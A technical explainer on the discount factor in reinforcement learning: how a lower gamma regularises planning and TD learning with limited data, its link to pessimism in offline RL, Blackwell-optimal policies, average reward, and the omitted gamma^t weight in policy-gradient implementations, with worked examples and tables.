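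Nguyen and colleagues suspect that the reward shift is responsible. Subtracting 3 from every reward lowers values by up to 3/(1 − γ), which is 300 at a gamma of 0.99 and 15,000 at 0.9998. However, if an episode ends after 150 steps, the shift can lower them by at most 450, even with a gamma of one. They also tracked the size of the network's gradients, which determine how strongly each update changes the weights. With the shifted reward, the gradients rose sharply at first and then settled at around 3,000 for all four discount factors of 0.99 and above. Since the network learned well at 0.99 but not at the other three, gradient size alone can't explain the difference.

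PPO gained much less from a higher gamma. With the scaled reward, setting gamma to one improved its best result on 50 bits from 5.53 to 5.02 guesses per bit, but worsened it on 300 bits from 8.04 to 8.19. PPO learns from sampled returns, and Nguyen and colleagues found that the variance of these returns stayed around 20 with a gamma of 0.99 but rose steeply without discounting. PPO also did badly at 0.99, so high variance can't be its only problem in this task.

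## Why can a lower gamma give a better policy when data are limited?

An agent that has to estimate the transition probabilities from a small sample can do better with a lower gamma, even if it keeps exact tables and solves the Bellman equation without error. This reason for lowering gamma is separate from the problems caused by neural networks, bootstrapping and noisy targets, which also make a high gamma hard to use.

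Suppose an agent chooses between two doors. Door A gives a reward of 1 at once and door B gives nothing. Each door then leads, with probability one half, to a rich room that pays 1 on every later step, and otherwise to a poor room that pays nothing. Door A is therefore better by exactly 1 at any gamma. The agent doesn't know these probabilities, so it tries each door four times and plans as if the observed frequencies were exact. If A led to the rich room once and B did so three times, the estimated values are:

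A: 1 + 0.25 × γ/(1 − γ)

B: 0.75 × γ/(1 − γ)

B then looks better at any gamma above 2/3. At 0.99 the estimates are 25.75 for A and 74.25 for B.

With four tries of each door, the agent picks the wrong one about 36 per cent of the time at a gamma of 0.9 or 0.99, but only 3.5 per cent of the time at 0.6. With a hundred tries of each door, the error rate falls to about 5 per cent at 0.9. At 0.99 it is about 42 per cent, because just two extra visits to the rich room outweigh the reward of 1.

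A low gamma can also make the policy worse. If B really led to the rich room three times in four and A only once in four, B would be better by 48.5 at an evaluation factor of 0.99. But an agent that planned with a factor of 0.4 would choose A no matter what data it had, because at that factor the rich room is worth at most 0.67 more than the poor one.

Amit, Meir and Ciosek (2020), in *Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning*, call it *discount regularisation* when a learner uses a guidance factor below the evaluation factor. Regularisation means making a learner follow its data less closely, so that it fits less of the random noise in the sample.

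### Fewer policies to choose from

Jiang and colleagues explain the benefit with an idea from supervised learning. A learner that selects from a large set of candidates is more likely to find one that fits its sample by luck. Here, the candidates are the policies that are optimal for at least one choice of transition probabilities, with the states, actions and rewards held fixed. In the example of the doors, only A can be optimal when gamma is below 0.5, but either door can be optimal when it is above 0.5.

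At a gamma of zero, only one policy qualifies, the one that takes the highest immediate reward in each state (assuming no ties). Raising gamma adds policies to this set and never removes any. To prove this, Jiang and colleagues take a policy that is optimal in some task at a low gamma and build a slower version of the task in which it is optimal at a higher gamma. If the two gammas are 0.5 and 0.9, the slower task keeps the agent in its current state with probability 8/9 on every step and otherwise moves it as before. The agent collects the same reward several times before it moves on, and every policy's value at 0.9 is five times its value in the original task at 0.5, so the same policy is still optimal.

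If the highest reward is not available in every state, then for a gamma close enough to one the set contains at least |A|^(|S| − 2) policies, where |A| is the number of actions and |S| the number of states. With 10 states and 2 actions, that is at least 256 of the 1,024 possible policies. The proof uses two states that the agent never leaves, one with a higher reward than the other. Given any policy, it sets the transitions in every other state so that the policy's action leads to the better of these two and any other action leads to the worse. The long-run gain from reaching the better state grows with γ/(1 − γ), so it outweighs any immediate loss once gamma is close enough to one. If the two states give rewards of 1 and 0.9 per step, the gain outweighs an immediate loss of 1 once gamma exceeds 10/11.

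### Two terms that pull in opposite directions

Jiang and colleagues then bound the *planning loss*. This is the largest amount, over all starting states, by which the agent's policy falls short of the best policy when both are judged in the true task with the evaluation factor. The bound is easier to read in terms of effective horizons. Let H be the horizon of the guidance factor, Hₑ the horizon of the evaluation factor, and n the number of samples for each pair of state and action. With probability at least 1 − δ,

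planning loss ≤ Rmax × [(Hₑ − H) + 2εH²], where ε = √(ln(2|S||A||Π|/δ)/(2n))

and |Π| is the number of policies that can be optimal at the guidance factor. The difference Hₑ − H is the cost of looking less far ahead, the same discount error that Petrik and Scherrer used for Tetris. The term 2εH² is the cost of planning with estimated transitions. It contains the square of the horizon because an error in one transition can misjudge a value as large as H × Rmax, and such errors add up over H steps.

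The table applies the bound to a task with 10 states, 2 actions, rewards of at most 1 and an evaluation factor of 0.99, with n = 10,900 and δ = 0.05. It counts all 1,024 policies at every gamma, which slightly overstates the estimation error.

| Guidance factor | Cost of the shorter horizon | Cost of estimated transitions | Bound on the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 98 | 0.2 | 98.2 |
| 0.9 | 90 | 5 | 95 |
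| 0.95 | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| 0.99 | 0 | 500 | 500 |

The bound is lowest at a horizon of H = 1/(4ε), which is ten steps here. Quadrupling the data halves ε, which doubles this horizon.

Like Petrik and Scherrer's bounds, this one is very loose. Even with nearly 11,000 samples per pair, it barely improves on the largest possible loss, which is 100. With fewer than about 110 samples per pair, the bound is smallest when gamma is zero, which means ignoring the future. The theorem supports lowering gamma when data are limited, but not any particular value.

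The bound also assumes that the agent knows the rewards. If the rewards could vary too, every policy could be optimal at every gamma, and the count would be useless. For that case, Jiang and colleagues prove a similar bound using *Rademacher complexity*, which measures how well a set of functions can match random plus and minus signs. In 10,000 random tasks, this measure rose steadily with gamma, but they did not prove that it always does.

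### The U-shaped loss

Jiang and colleagues tested the prediction on 1,000 random tasks with 10 states and 2 actions. Each action led to one of five possible next states with random probabilities, average rewards lay between 0 and 1, and the evaluation factor was 0.99. For every task they generated 1,000 datasets at each of four sizes, from 5 to 50 trajectories of ten random actions. The average number of observations per state-action pair ranged from only 2.5 in the smallest datasets to 25 in the largest. The agent estimated the task from these data and solved the estimated task exactly with guidance factors from 0 to 0.99.

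In the task plotted as typical, planning loss fell as gamma rose from zero, reached a minimum well below 0.99, and then rose again. With more data, the whole curve was lower and its minimum was at a higher gamma. The best gamma, averaged over all tasks, also rose with the amount of data but stayed below about 0.65 even with 50 trajectories. In almost every individual task, the best gamma was positively correlated with the amount of data.

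In a related test with known rewards and 2 to 20 samples per state-action pair, they scored each policy in both the estimated task and the true one. As gamma rose to 0.99, the loss in the estimated task kept falling, while the loss in the true task was again U-shaped. Loss that falls in the estimated task but rises in the true one is the usual sign of overfitting. Optimisation errors can't explain it, because the agent solved each estimated task exactly.

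The same pattern appeared in UCT, a search algorithm that samples possible futures from the current state and uses the results to choose an action. UCT had an accurate simulator but limited computing time, and its samples served as the data. On a benchmark in which a robot inspects and collects rocks, an intermediate search depth gave the highest reward, and the best depth increased as the number of sampled futures rose from 5,000 to 100,000.

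### A penalty on large values

Temporal-difference learning has no estimated model to overfit, but Amit and colleagues show that a lower gamma regularises it too. Their argument takes a few lines of algebra. Let γₑ be the evaluation factor and γ a lower guidance factor. The ordinary update changes V(s) by

η[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

Taking a factor of γ/γₑ out of the bracket gives

η(γ/γₑ) × [(γₑ/γ)r + γₑV(s′) − (γₑ/γ)V(s)]

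The next value now has the higher factor, but V(s) has a coefficient of γₑ/γ when it should have one. Splitting off the excess gives

η′[ξr + γₑV(s′) − V(s)] − η′ × 2λV(s)

with a learning rate of η′ = ηγ/γₑ, a reward scale of ξ = γₑ/γ and a coefficient of λ = (γₑ − γ)/(2γ). The bracket is an ordinary update with the higher factor and slightly larger rewards. The remaining term pulls V(s) towards zero.

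Suppose a designer uses a discount factor of 0.9 in place of 0.99. The equivalent update with 0.99 multiplies the reward by 1.1, divides the learning rate by 1.1, and sets λ to 0.05. For example, let the reward be 1, V(s) be 5 and V(s′) be 6. The update with 0.9 has an error of 1 + 0.9 × 6 − 5 = 1.4. The update with 0.99 has an error of 1.1 + 0.99 × 6 − 5 = 2.04, and the regularization term subtracts 2λV(s) = 0.5, which leaves 1.54. Dividing by 1.1 for the lower learning rate gives 1.4 again.

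The term 2λV(s) is the slope of λV(s)², and the bracketed term comes from the slope of half the squared error, with the target held fixed. Learning with a gamma of 0.9 therefore minimises half the squared error plus 0.05 times the squared value. Amit and colleagues' loss function omits the factor of one half, so implementing it with the full squared error requires a coefficient of 0.1 to reproduce the lower gamma.

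This identity is exact, and it also holds when a neural network computes the values. Similar identities hold for SARSA and for updates that bootstrap after several steps. If values are in a table and the data cover all states equally, the penalty is the same as *L2 regularisation*, the standard penalty on the squares of a model's parameters. The identity doesn't imply that the penalty helps, because that depends on the data.

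Amit and colleagues tested when a lower gamma helps by estimating the values of a random policy in 1,000 random tasks on a four-by-four grid, with an evaluation discount factor of 0.99. They used one to eight trajectories of 50 steps, and a lower gamma reduced the error of TD learning most when the data were scarcest. L2 regularisation gave about the same gain.

Lowering gamma also helped more when the samples covered the states evenly. This fits the algebra, since the update penalises a state only when the agent visits it. The benefit was also larger when the process *mixed* slowly, meaning that the agent's position depended on its starting point for a long time. A short trajectory then covers only part of the state space, so estimates from it vary more.

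The two forms of regularisation, a lower gamma and an L2 penalty, worked better together than alone in a test where the agent repeatedly improved its policy using eight short trajectories per round. The loss was 58 with a gamma of 0.99 and no penalty. The best lower gamma reduced it to 52, the best L2 penalty to 50, and the best combination to 47.

### Simulated robots with few steps

Amit and colleagues also ran experiments in MuJoCo, a physics simulator in which agents learn to make jointed bodies run or hop. They trained TD3, an actor-critic method, for at most 200,000 steps, with 20 runs per setting, and scored the final policies on undiscounted return. At 200,000 steps, guidance factors of around 0.99 were best. With less experience, lower factors generally did better. On the four-legged Ant, for example, the best factor at 100,000 steps was 0.8, which gives a horizon of five steps.

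With gamma fixed at 0.999, L2 regularisation of the critic helped more than lowering gamma in some of these tests, such as the two-legged HalfCheetah after 25,000 steps, and less in others. The effects of the two methods therefore match less closely with neural networks than on small grids.

These runs are weaker evidence about overfitting than the grid experiments. TD3 made one update per step of experience, so an agent with half the data also had half as many updates. A lower gamma makes values converge faster, and that alone could favour it in a short run. Training for the same number of updates on datasets of different sizes would separate the effect of faster convergence from that of reduced overfitting.

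### An uneven prior

*Rethinking Discount Regularization* (Rathnam, Parbhoo and colleagues, 2024) is more critical of this method. It proves that planning with a lower discount factor gives the same policy as planning with the full factor in an altered task. With probability 1 − ε, the agent in the altered task follows the transition probabilities estimated from the data. With probability ε, it moves to a state drawn from a distribution that is the same for every state and action. If the lower (guidance) factor is γ and the full (evaluation) factor is γₑ, then ε is (γₑ − γ)/γₑ, or 1/11 when 0.9 replaces 0.99.

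The random jump's destination doesn't depend on the agent's action, so the jump adds the same amount to the value of every action. It therefore doesn't change which action is best and can be dropped. This leaves the original transitions with a discount factor of (1 − ε)γₑ, which is the guidance factor.

An agent with a lower gamma thus plans as if its actions had more similar consequences than the data indicate. In Bayesian terms, it has a *prior*, a belief about the transitions that it held before seeing the data. One can express the strength of a prior as a number of imaginary observations. With α imaginary observations and c real ones, the prior has a weight of α/(c + α) in the final estimate. An ordinary prior has a fixed α, so its weight shrinks as real data accumulate. A lower gamma instead fixes the weight at ε for every action in every state, which requires

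α = c × (γₑ − γ)/γ

Using a discount factor of 0.9 instead of 0.99 adds one imaginary observation for an action the agent has tried ten times, and a hundred for an action tried a thousand times. Rathnam and colleagues describe this as stronger regularisation where there are more data. The prior makes up the same share of the estimate in both cases, but the estimate for the well-known action no longer needs it, and the estimate for the poorly known one may need much more. The penalty of Amit and colleagues behaves in the same way, since every visit to a state adds another error to fit and applies the penalty again.

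### Setting the strength for each action

Their remedy is to choose a separate weight for each pair of state and action. They pull the estimated transitions towards a uniform distribution over all N states and derive the weight that minimises the expected squared error:

ε* = K/(K + c), where K = Σ T(1 − T) / Σ (1/N − T)²

Here T is the probability of each next state, and both sums run over next states. The numerator of K measures how noisy the samples are, and the denominator measures how far the uniform distribution is from the true one. If an action leads to five of ten states with equal probability, K is 0.8/0.1 = 8. The weight of the prior is then 62 per cent after 5 observations, 14 per cent after 50 and 1.6 per cent after 500. If the action always leads to the same state, K is zero and the prior gets no weight. The agent does not know the true probabilities, so it has to use estimates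 in the formula.

Rathnam and colleagues compared the methods on 5,000 datasets from each of three small environments. When every action had the same number of observations, a lower gamma and a uniform prior gave identical losses, as the theorem predicts. When starting states and actions were chosen at random, the counts differed slightly, and a uniform prior of fixed strength did better than a lower gamma in two environments and about equally well in the third. One of those two was the random ten-state task of Jiang and colleagues, where a lower gamma was already known to help. The separate weights came close to or beat the best global setting without any tuning.

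The other environment with a clear difference was River Swim, where an agent can drift left towards a small reward or swim right against the current towards a large one. A prior that encoded which action moves left and which moves right gave even lower losses. A lower gamma can't encode this knowledge, because it implies the same prior for both actions.

In a simulator of chemotherapy for a type of brain tumour, a lower gamma and a fixed uniform prior performed about equally well, but both did much worse when their strength was poorly chosen. The separate weights avoided that risk and gave nearly the lowest loss.

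The remedy has so far worked only for agents that estimate transitions. Rathnam and colleagues also tried setting separate weights in a version of Q-learning, but the results were worse than with a single global setting. The weights minimised the error of each value on its own, whereas a good policy depends on the differences between values. Their method for transition models has a milder form of the same weakness, since a model that is accurate on average can still be wrong about the one transition that decides the policy.

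### Pessimism in offline learning

In *offline* reinforcement learning, the agent learns from a fixed dataset. Errors are more dangerous in this setting because an agent that overrates an unfamiliar action can't try it and correct the estimate. Most offline methods therefore add *pessimism*, such as a penalty on actions that are rare in the data.

Hu, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *On the Role of Discount Factor in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, argue that a lower gamma has two effects in offline RL. One is to regularise a method that is already pessimistic. They prove a bound with the same two opposing terms as before, but the estimation error now also depends on coverage, which is how well the data represent the situations the best policy would meet. Poor coverage and small datasets both favour a lower gamma.

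The other part is pessimism itself. Suppose that on each step, with probability ε, an adversary may choose the distribution of the agent's next state. The adversary always picks the worst state, so the value of acting well becomes

v(s) = max over a of [r(s, a) + γₑ(1 − ε) E v(s′)] + γₑε × (lowest value of any state)

The last term is the same for every state and action, so the best policy is again the one for a discount factor of (1 − ε)γₑ. Hu and colleagues use this equivalence to prove that, if the dataset is large enough, lowering gamma by a suitable amount gives a performance guarantee without any other form of pessimism.

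The word "pessimism" can be misleading here. The theorem of Rathnam and colleagues shows that the destination of the jump doesn't affect the policy, so an optimistic agent that expected to jump to the best state with probability ε would act the same way as a pessimistic one. A lower gamma makes an agent discount all its predictions equally and does not specifically steer it away from actions with little data. Hu and colleagues acknowledge this limitation of a single factor and give it as the reason why a lower gamma alone falls short of the best offline methods.

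Their experiments still show large effects. They trained several offline methods on MuJoCo recordings of 50 trajectories from a moderately good policy and up to 100 fragments of random behaviour. The table gives scores for TD3+BC, a version of TD3 that also imitates the data, on a scale from roughly 0 to 100.

| Task | Random fragments added | Score with 0.99 | Score with 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
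| Walker2d | 0 | 62.0 | 52.2 |
| Walker2d | 100 | 2.1 | 46.6 |
| Hopper | 0 | 52.5 | 51.0 |
| Hopper | 100 | 1.5 | 46.3 |
| HalfCheetah | 0 | 45.3 | 46.9 |
| HalfCheetah | 100 | 47.3 | 46.1 |

On clean data, the lower discount factor reduced the score on Walker2d by ten points and made little difference on the other tasks. With 100 random fragments added, it prevented a near-total collapse in scores on two of the three tasks. A shortage of data can't fully explain that collapse, because the good trajectories were still in the dataset. Runaway value estimates like those in deep Q-networks could also cause it, and we can't tell the two explanations apart from the scores alone. In a separate test with 100 fragments and up to 1,000 good trajectories, the best discount factor rose with the number of good trajectories, as the theory predicts.

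To test pessimism on its own, Hu and colleagues used an actor-critic method with an ensemble of value networks and no other offline technique. On a task where a simulated hand manipulates a pen, the method scored 97.1 with a gamma of 0.95 and 3.6 with 0.99. On a door-opening task it scored 106.4 with 0.9 and 2.2 with 0.99, but on a ball-moving task it failed with either. Ensembles are also a common way to make offline learning more cautious, so the lower gamma may not have been the only source of pessimism. Each result averages only three runs.

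### When a short horizon costs little

The bound of Jiang and colleagues depends on the sizes of the task and the dataset but not on the task's structure. Lefebvre and Durand (2025), in *On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability*, add two properties of the task. The *value-function variation*, κ, is the largest difference between the values of any two states under the best policy. The *action variation*, δ, measures how much the choice of action changes the probabilities of the next state. It ranges from 0, when actions have no influence on the next state, to 2, when they lead to entirely different states.

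Their bound on the cost of a short horizon is

κ × (γ_B − γ)/(1 − γ_B) × (δ/2)/(1 − γ_B(1 − δ/2))

where γ_B is the Blackwell discount factor, above which the best policy no longer changes. With a γ_B of 0.9 and a guidance factor of 0.5, the bound is 4κ when δ is 2, about 1.4κ when δ is 0.1, and zero when δ is zero. An online shop whose recommendations today have no effect on which customers arrive tomorrow loses nothing by planning with a gamma of zero. The same two properties also limit the loss from estimated transitions. Computing the bound requires the true task, so in practice it can only guide a designer's judgement.

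*Partial observability*, where the agent can't see the full state, can weaken the link between actions and later observations. Lefebvre and Durand generated 10,000 random tasks with ten states and merged the states into fewer and fewer observations. The Blackwell factor tended to fall along with the number of observations. With a single observation, the agent had to take the same action at every step, and a gamma of zero was enough to find the best one.

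Even with all ten states visible, planning with a gamma of zero in these tasks lost only a few per cent of the optimal value on average. In random tasks of this type, the agent's early actions soon have little effect on where it ends up. The random tasks of Jiang and colleagues are similar, which may be why such low discount factors did well there. In a maze, where one wrong turn can add a hundred steps, the best factor would probably be much higher.

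Lefebvre and Durand also trained PPO to balance a pole on a moving cart, with random noise added to its sensors. Without noise, the highest discount factor, 0.98, gave the best results. With a small amount of noise, a lower one sometimes did better, and with a large amount the agent failed at every factor. The next factor below 0.98 was 0.73, so the experiment did not test any horizons between about 4 and 50 steps.

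Partial observability can also favour a longer horizon if the agent remembers its observations. In *Expected Free Energy as Belief-Dependent Utility for rho-POMDPs* (2026), agents face hidden states that they can identify by making several observations before they act. With a gamma of 0.9, an agent designed to value information behaved identically to one that planned only for reward, and stopped observing just as early. With a gamma of 0.99, the agent that valued information succeeded more often than the other, by 7 percentage points in a diagnosis task and 22 in a task of choosing between uncertain options. Lefebvre and Durand's agents acted on their latest observation alone, so gathering information could not help them.

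### Choosing the factor from data

Since the best guidance factor depends on both the data and the task, Jiang and colleagues suggest choosing it by *cross-validation*. The agent splits its data into three parts, computes policies from two of them with various guidance factors, and scores each policy with the evaluation factor in a model estimated from the third. It repeats this, holding out each part in turn, and keeps the guidance factor with the best average score. Across 10,000 random tasks, this did nearly as well at each dataset size as the best fixed factor for that size, although no fixed factor was best at all sizes.

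The method is biased because a model estimated from very few observations contains too little randomness and can make short-sighted policies look good. Rathnam and colleagues add that the datasets that most need regularisation are often too small to split.

Some current methods set gamma regardless of the amount of data. *XQCfD* (2026), which trains actor-critic agents using earlier data, sets the effective horizon to one fifth of the episode length and keeps gamma between 0.95 and 0.995. For a 500-step episode, gamma is 0.99 whether the agent has a thousand transitions or a million. This rule helps prevent a horizon that is too short for the task, but it doesn't adjust gamma to reduce overfitting when data are limited.

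In some tasks, gamma can't be lowered very far. *An Informational Curse of Horizon in Goal-Conditioned Policy Learning* (2026) points to tasks where the agent gets a reward only on reaching a distant goal. A reward 200 steps away has a weight of 0.13 at a gamma of 0.99 but only 0.00004 at 0.95, which any error in the estimates would obscure. Small reductions may still help. In the largest of three simulated mazes, with the reward at the goal set to 100, Hu and colleagues raised the success score from 37.8 to 45.7 by lowering gamma from 0.99 to 0.98.

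*OPRIDE* (2026) lowers gamma only where the value estimates are least certain. It learns offline, using a reward function estimated from people's preferences between recorded behaviours. Several value networks evaluate each transition, and the transitions where their estimates differ most get a smaller discount factor. Unlike a global reduction, this penalises uncertain actions specifically, provided that the estimated future value is positive. If it is negative, a smaller discount factor makes the uncertain action look better.

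## What does the agent optimise when gamma is lower than the task's own factor?

A guidance factor below the evaluation factor may leave the best policy unchanged, as 0.8 did for the can-collecting robot. When it does change the best policy, more data and a better network don't help, because the agent still optimises the return discounted by the guidance factor.

Suppose an agent can take a reward of 1 now or a reward of 2 after ten steps, and either choice ends the task. The delayed reward is worth 2γ¹⁰, which exceeds 1 only when gamma is above 0.933. When gamma is 0.9, the delayed reward is worth 0.70, so the agent takes the immediate one. If the task's own factor is one, this choice halves the agent's score.

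The same thing can happen when the agent makes a choice repeatedly. Suppose a short loop takes five steps and ends with a reward of 5, and a long loop takes ten steps and ends with a reward of 20. The long loop earns twice as much per step, but the agent prefers two short loops to one long one if 5γ⁴ + 5γ⁹ > 20γ⁹, which holds when gamma is below 3^(−1/5), or about 0.803. *Average Reward Adjusted Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2020) gives the same threshold for an example in which an agent with a lower gamma stays in the wrong loop.

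A low gamma can stop an agent from finishing its task. In an example from *Relating Reinforcement Learning to Dynamic Programming-Based Planning* (2026), an agent starts five moves from a goal. The moves towards it cost 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, while staying at the start costs 1 per step. Without discounting, the trip costs 15 and staying forever has infinite cost. At a gamma of 0.9, the trip costs 11.4 and staying forever costs only 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, so the best discounted policy is to stay. The agent leaves only if gamma is above about 0.916.

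### The last threshold

In all these examples, the choice stops changing once gamma is high enough. David Blackwell proved in 1962 that every Markov decision process with finitely many states and actions has a policy, called *Blackwell-optimal*, that is optimal for all discount factors sufficiently close to one.

*Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs* (Grand-Clément and Petrik, 2023) outlines the proof. The value of a fixed policy solves a set of linear equations with gamma in the coefficients, so it is a ratio of two polynomials in gamma. The difference between two policies' values is also such a ratio, so unless it is zero everywhere, it is zero at only finitely many gammas. Since there are finitely many policies and states, there is a last gamma at which any two policies' values cross, and no ranking changes above it.

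The *Blackwell discount factor* is the lowest threshold above which the set of optimal policies stays the same. It is 5/7 for the can-collecting robot. Grand-Clément and Petrik show that finding a gamma above which one particular policy stays optimal isn't enough. In their example, the agent chooses between three actions:

| Action | Rewards | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 at once | 1 |
| 2 | 6 after one step, −8 after two | 6γ − 8γ² |
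| 3 | 8/3 after one step, −16/9 after two | (8/3)γ − (16/9)γ² |

Action 1 is best when gamma is below 1/4 or above 1/2, and action 2 is best in between. At exactly 3/4, action 3 ties with action 1, as both are worth 1. A program that solves the task at that gamma may return action 3, which is worth only 8/9 without discounting. The Blackwell discount factor is therefore 3/4, even though action 1 is optimal from 1/2 upwards.

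Grand-Clément and Petrik also prove that the best policy can switch back and forth any number of times as gamma rises, even in a task with only two policies. So a designer who gets the same policy at several gammas can't conclude that it will stay the best at every higher gamma.

### A bound that is too close to one

It would help to know in advance how high gamma must be. Grand-Clément and Petrik derive a general bound for tasks in which all probabilities and rewards are fractions with a common denominator m. Any gamma at which two policies tie is then a root of a polynomial with whole-number coefficients, and so is the number one. Two different roots of such a polynomial can't be arbitrarily close together. The Blackwell discount factor is therefore below 1 − η, where

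η = 1/[2N^(N/2 + 2) (L + 1)^N], N = 2|S| − 1, L = 2|S| × r × m^(2|S|) × 4^|S|

Here |S| is the number of states and r/m is the largest reward in absolute value.

For the can-collecting robot, |S| is 2, m is 10 and r is 20, so η is about 5 × 10⁻²⁴. The formula guarantees the right policy at an effective horizon of about 2 × 10²³ steps, although any horizon above 3.5 steps is enough. With ten states, m = 10 and rewards of at most 1, η is about 10⁻⁵⁵³. Standard computer arithmetic would round gamma to exactly one in both cases.

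The bound matters more for theory, because it gives the first method for finding Blackwell-optimal policies by solving a single discounted problem without assumptions about how the states are connected. Linear programming can solve that problem in polynomial time because its running time depends on the number of digits in gamma, not on the effective horizon. Policy iteration may be very slow at such gammas. All these methods need the exact transition probabilities. Even if a learning agent knew the threshold, a lower gamma might work better when data are limited.

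### Average reward

When undiscounted totals are infinite, a common alternative score is the *average reward*, the expected reward per step in the long run:

g = limit of (1/T) × E[r₀ + r₁ + … + r_(T−1)] as T grows

If the can-collecting robot searches when its battery is high and recharges when it is low, the battery is high on five steps out of six. The robot earns 2 on each of those steps and nothing on the others, so its average reward is 1.667 per step. If it also searches when the battery is low, the average is 1.5.

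Discounted values are closely related to this score. The weights (1 − γ), (1 − γ)γ, (1 − γ)γ² and so on add up to one, so (1 − γ) times a discounted value is a weighted average of future rewards. As gamma rises, this average covers more steps, and the starting state matters less. For the policy that recharges:

| Gamma | (1 − γ) × value of a high battery | (1 − γ) × value of a low battery |
|---|---|---|
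| 0.5 | 1.818 | 0.909 |
| 0.9 | 1.695 | 1.525 |
| 0.99 | 1.669 | 1.653 |
| 0.999 | 1.667 | 1.665 |

Both columns approach 1.667. A Blackwell-optimal policy therefore also has the highest average reward. But a policy with the highest average reward may not be Blackwell-optimal, because one-time rewards don't affect the average. For example, if two policies earn the same rewards except that one also collects a bonus of 100 on its first step, they have the same average reward, but only the one with the bonus can be Blackwell-optimal.

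*Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem* (Naik, Shariff and colleagues, 2019) discusses a stronger relation, which holds at every gamma and not only in the limit. If we average the state values, weighting each by the share of time the agent spends in that state, then (1 − γ) times the result equals the average reward. At a gamma of 0.9, the robot's weighted average is (5/6) × 16.95 + (1/6) × 15.25 = 16.67, and a tenth of that is the average reward, 1.667. The relation holds because an agent that starts from its long-run mix of states has the same expected reward on every step.

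This might suggest that gamma makes no difference in a continuing task, but Q-learning and similar methods don't maximise the weighted value. They pick the action with the highest discounted value in each state and ignore how that choice changes the time spent in each state. At a gamma of 0.5, the robot's two policies compare as follows:

| On a low battery | Value of high | Value of low | Share of time on high | Weighted value |
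|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 3.71 | 2.29 | 1/2 | 3.00 |
| Recharge | 3.64 | 1.82 | 5/6 | 3.33 |

Searching is better from either state, but recharging has the higher weighted value because it keeps the robot in the more valuable state for longer. Q-learning with a gamma of 0.5 would learn to search and earn 1.5 per step, when it could earn 1.667 by recharging.

### Is discounted control an optimisation problem?

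Naik and colleagues argue that discounting is unsuitable for continuing tasks when the agent uses function approximation. The usual definition calls a policy optimal if it has the highest discounted value in every state. With a table, such a policy always exists, because the agent can choose the best action for each state separately. A neural network of limited size can't represent every policy. Of two policies it can represent, each may have the higher value in some states, so the definition gives no way to rank them.

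For example, suppose two rooms look identical to an agent without memory. The left button gives a reward of 1 in room A, the right button gives 1.2 in room B, and neither gives anything in the other room. Whichever button it presses, the agent changes rooms with probability 0.1. At a gamma of 0.9, always pressing left is worth 6.79 from A and 3.21 from B, while always pressing right is worth 3.86 from A and 8.14 from B. Pressing at random gives a value between these two in each room, so no policy available to this agent is best from both rooms.

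Fixing the probability of starting in each state gives every policy a single score, its expected discounted return from the start, which the agent can maximise. Pressing left is best if the agent starts in A, and pressing right is best if a coin toss decides the starting room. Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning*, use an objective of this kind. They prove that, in a task with a time limit, any finite set of policies contains at least one that is Blackwell-optimal within the set.

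If gamma is too low, even a well-defined objective can favour the wrong policy. In a version of an example by Ayoub and colleagues, a quick policy reaches the goal nine times in ten, for a value of 0.9γ. A reliable policy always reaches it, but one or two steps later, for a value of 0.9γ² + 0.1γ³. The quick policy has the higher value whenever gamma is below about 0.908. When gamma is closer to one, discounting only breaks ties between equally successful policies, in favour of the faster one. This is how discounting can shorten a language model's answers without making them less accurate.

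Naik and colleagues anticipate this reply and object that a long-lived agent may never return to its starting states, so those states deserve no special weight. In the two-room example, an agent that starts in A with a gamma of 0.9 presses left forever to gain more reward in its first few steps. It earns 0.5 per step on average, although pressing right would earn 0.6. They argue that any other fixed weighting of the states is extra information that the designer must supply.

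A start-state distribution does define an optimisation problem, so this objection is about which goal to choose. The paper's title is therefore too strong, unless it refers only to the state-by-state definition. Every episode of an episodic task begins from the starting states, and Naik and colleagues limit their argument to continuing tasks. Even in a continuing task, an investor may have good reason to value early returns more. But for a system that controls the temperature of a data centre for years, early rewards have no special importance, and average reward is closer to what its owner wants.

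Raising gamma would reconcile the two objectives. In the two-room example, pressing right is best from either room once gamma is above about 0.98. Naik and colleagues point out that the designer doesn't know this threshold in advance and that learning becomes less stable as gamma approaches one. They recommend maximising average reward directly.

Optimising the average reward has its own difficulties. Grand-Clément and Petrik note that the average can jump when the policy changes only slightly. If an agent stays forever in a room that gives a reward of 1 per step, its average is 1. If it leaves with probability 0.0001 per step and gets no more reward after that, its average is zero. The Bellman operator for average reward also isn't a contraction and may have several fixed points. Reward centering combines discounting with the average-reward approach by subtracting an estimate of the average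 reward from every reward.

### The missing weight in policy gradients

Many actor-critic methods don't quite follow the discounted objective either. To raise the expected discounted return J from the start of an episode, an actor should adjust its parameters θ along the gradient, the direction in which J rises fastest:

∇J = E[Σ γᵗ × Q(sₜ, aₜ) × ∇ log π(aₜ|sₜ)]

The sum runs over the steps t of an episode. Q is the discounted value of the action the agent took, and the last factor is the change in θ that makes this action more likely. Gamma appears inside Q, where it discounts later rewards relative to step t, and in the factor γᵗ, which discounts step t itself relative to the start of the episode.

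Common implementations leave out the weight γᵗ. At a gamma of 0.99, an update from step 500 should have a weight of 0.0066, but these implementations give it a weight of one. In *Is the Policy Gradient a Gradient?*, Nota and Thomas (2019) reviewed the eight policy-gradient algorithms, including PPO and TD3, in Stable Baselines, a popular software library. All eight omit the weight, but only one of the original papers mentions the omission, and two make false statements about the gradient.

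Whether omitting the gamma^t weight from the policy update is an error depends on the factor used for evaluation. If that factor is one, every step should have a weight of one, and the only approximation is the critic's lower gamma. *On the Convergence of Discounted Policy Gradient Methods* (2022) accordingly treats the usual update as a biased estimate of the undiscounted gradient. If the task itself is discounted by gamma, the critic's gamma is correct and the error is the missing weight.

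In *Bias in Natural Actor-Critic Algorithms*, Thomas (2014) used a simple task to show the effect this omission can have. The state rises from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01 whatever the agent does, and the reward is minus the squared difference between the action and the state. The policy has one parameter, the average action, which is the same in every state. Without discounting, the best average action is about 0.5. Discounting gives early states more weight, which lowers the best average action to about 0.45 at a gamma of 0.995 and about 0.01 at 0.5. Algorithms with the correct weight found the new optimum at each gamma, while those without it stayed near 0.5.

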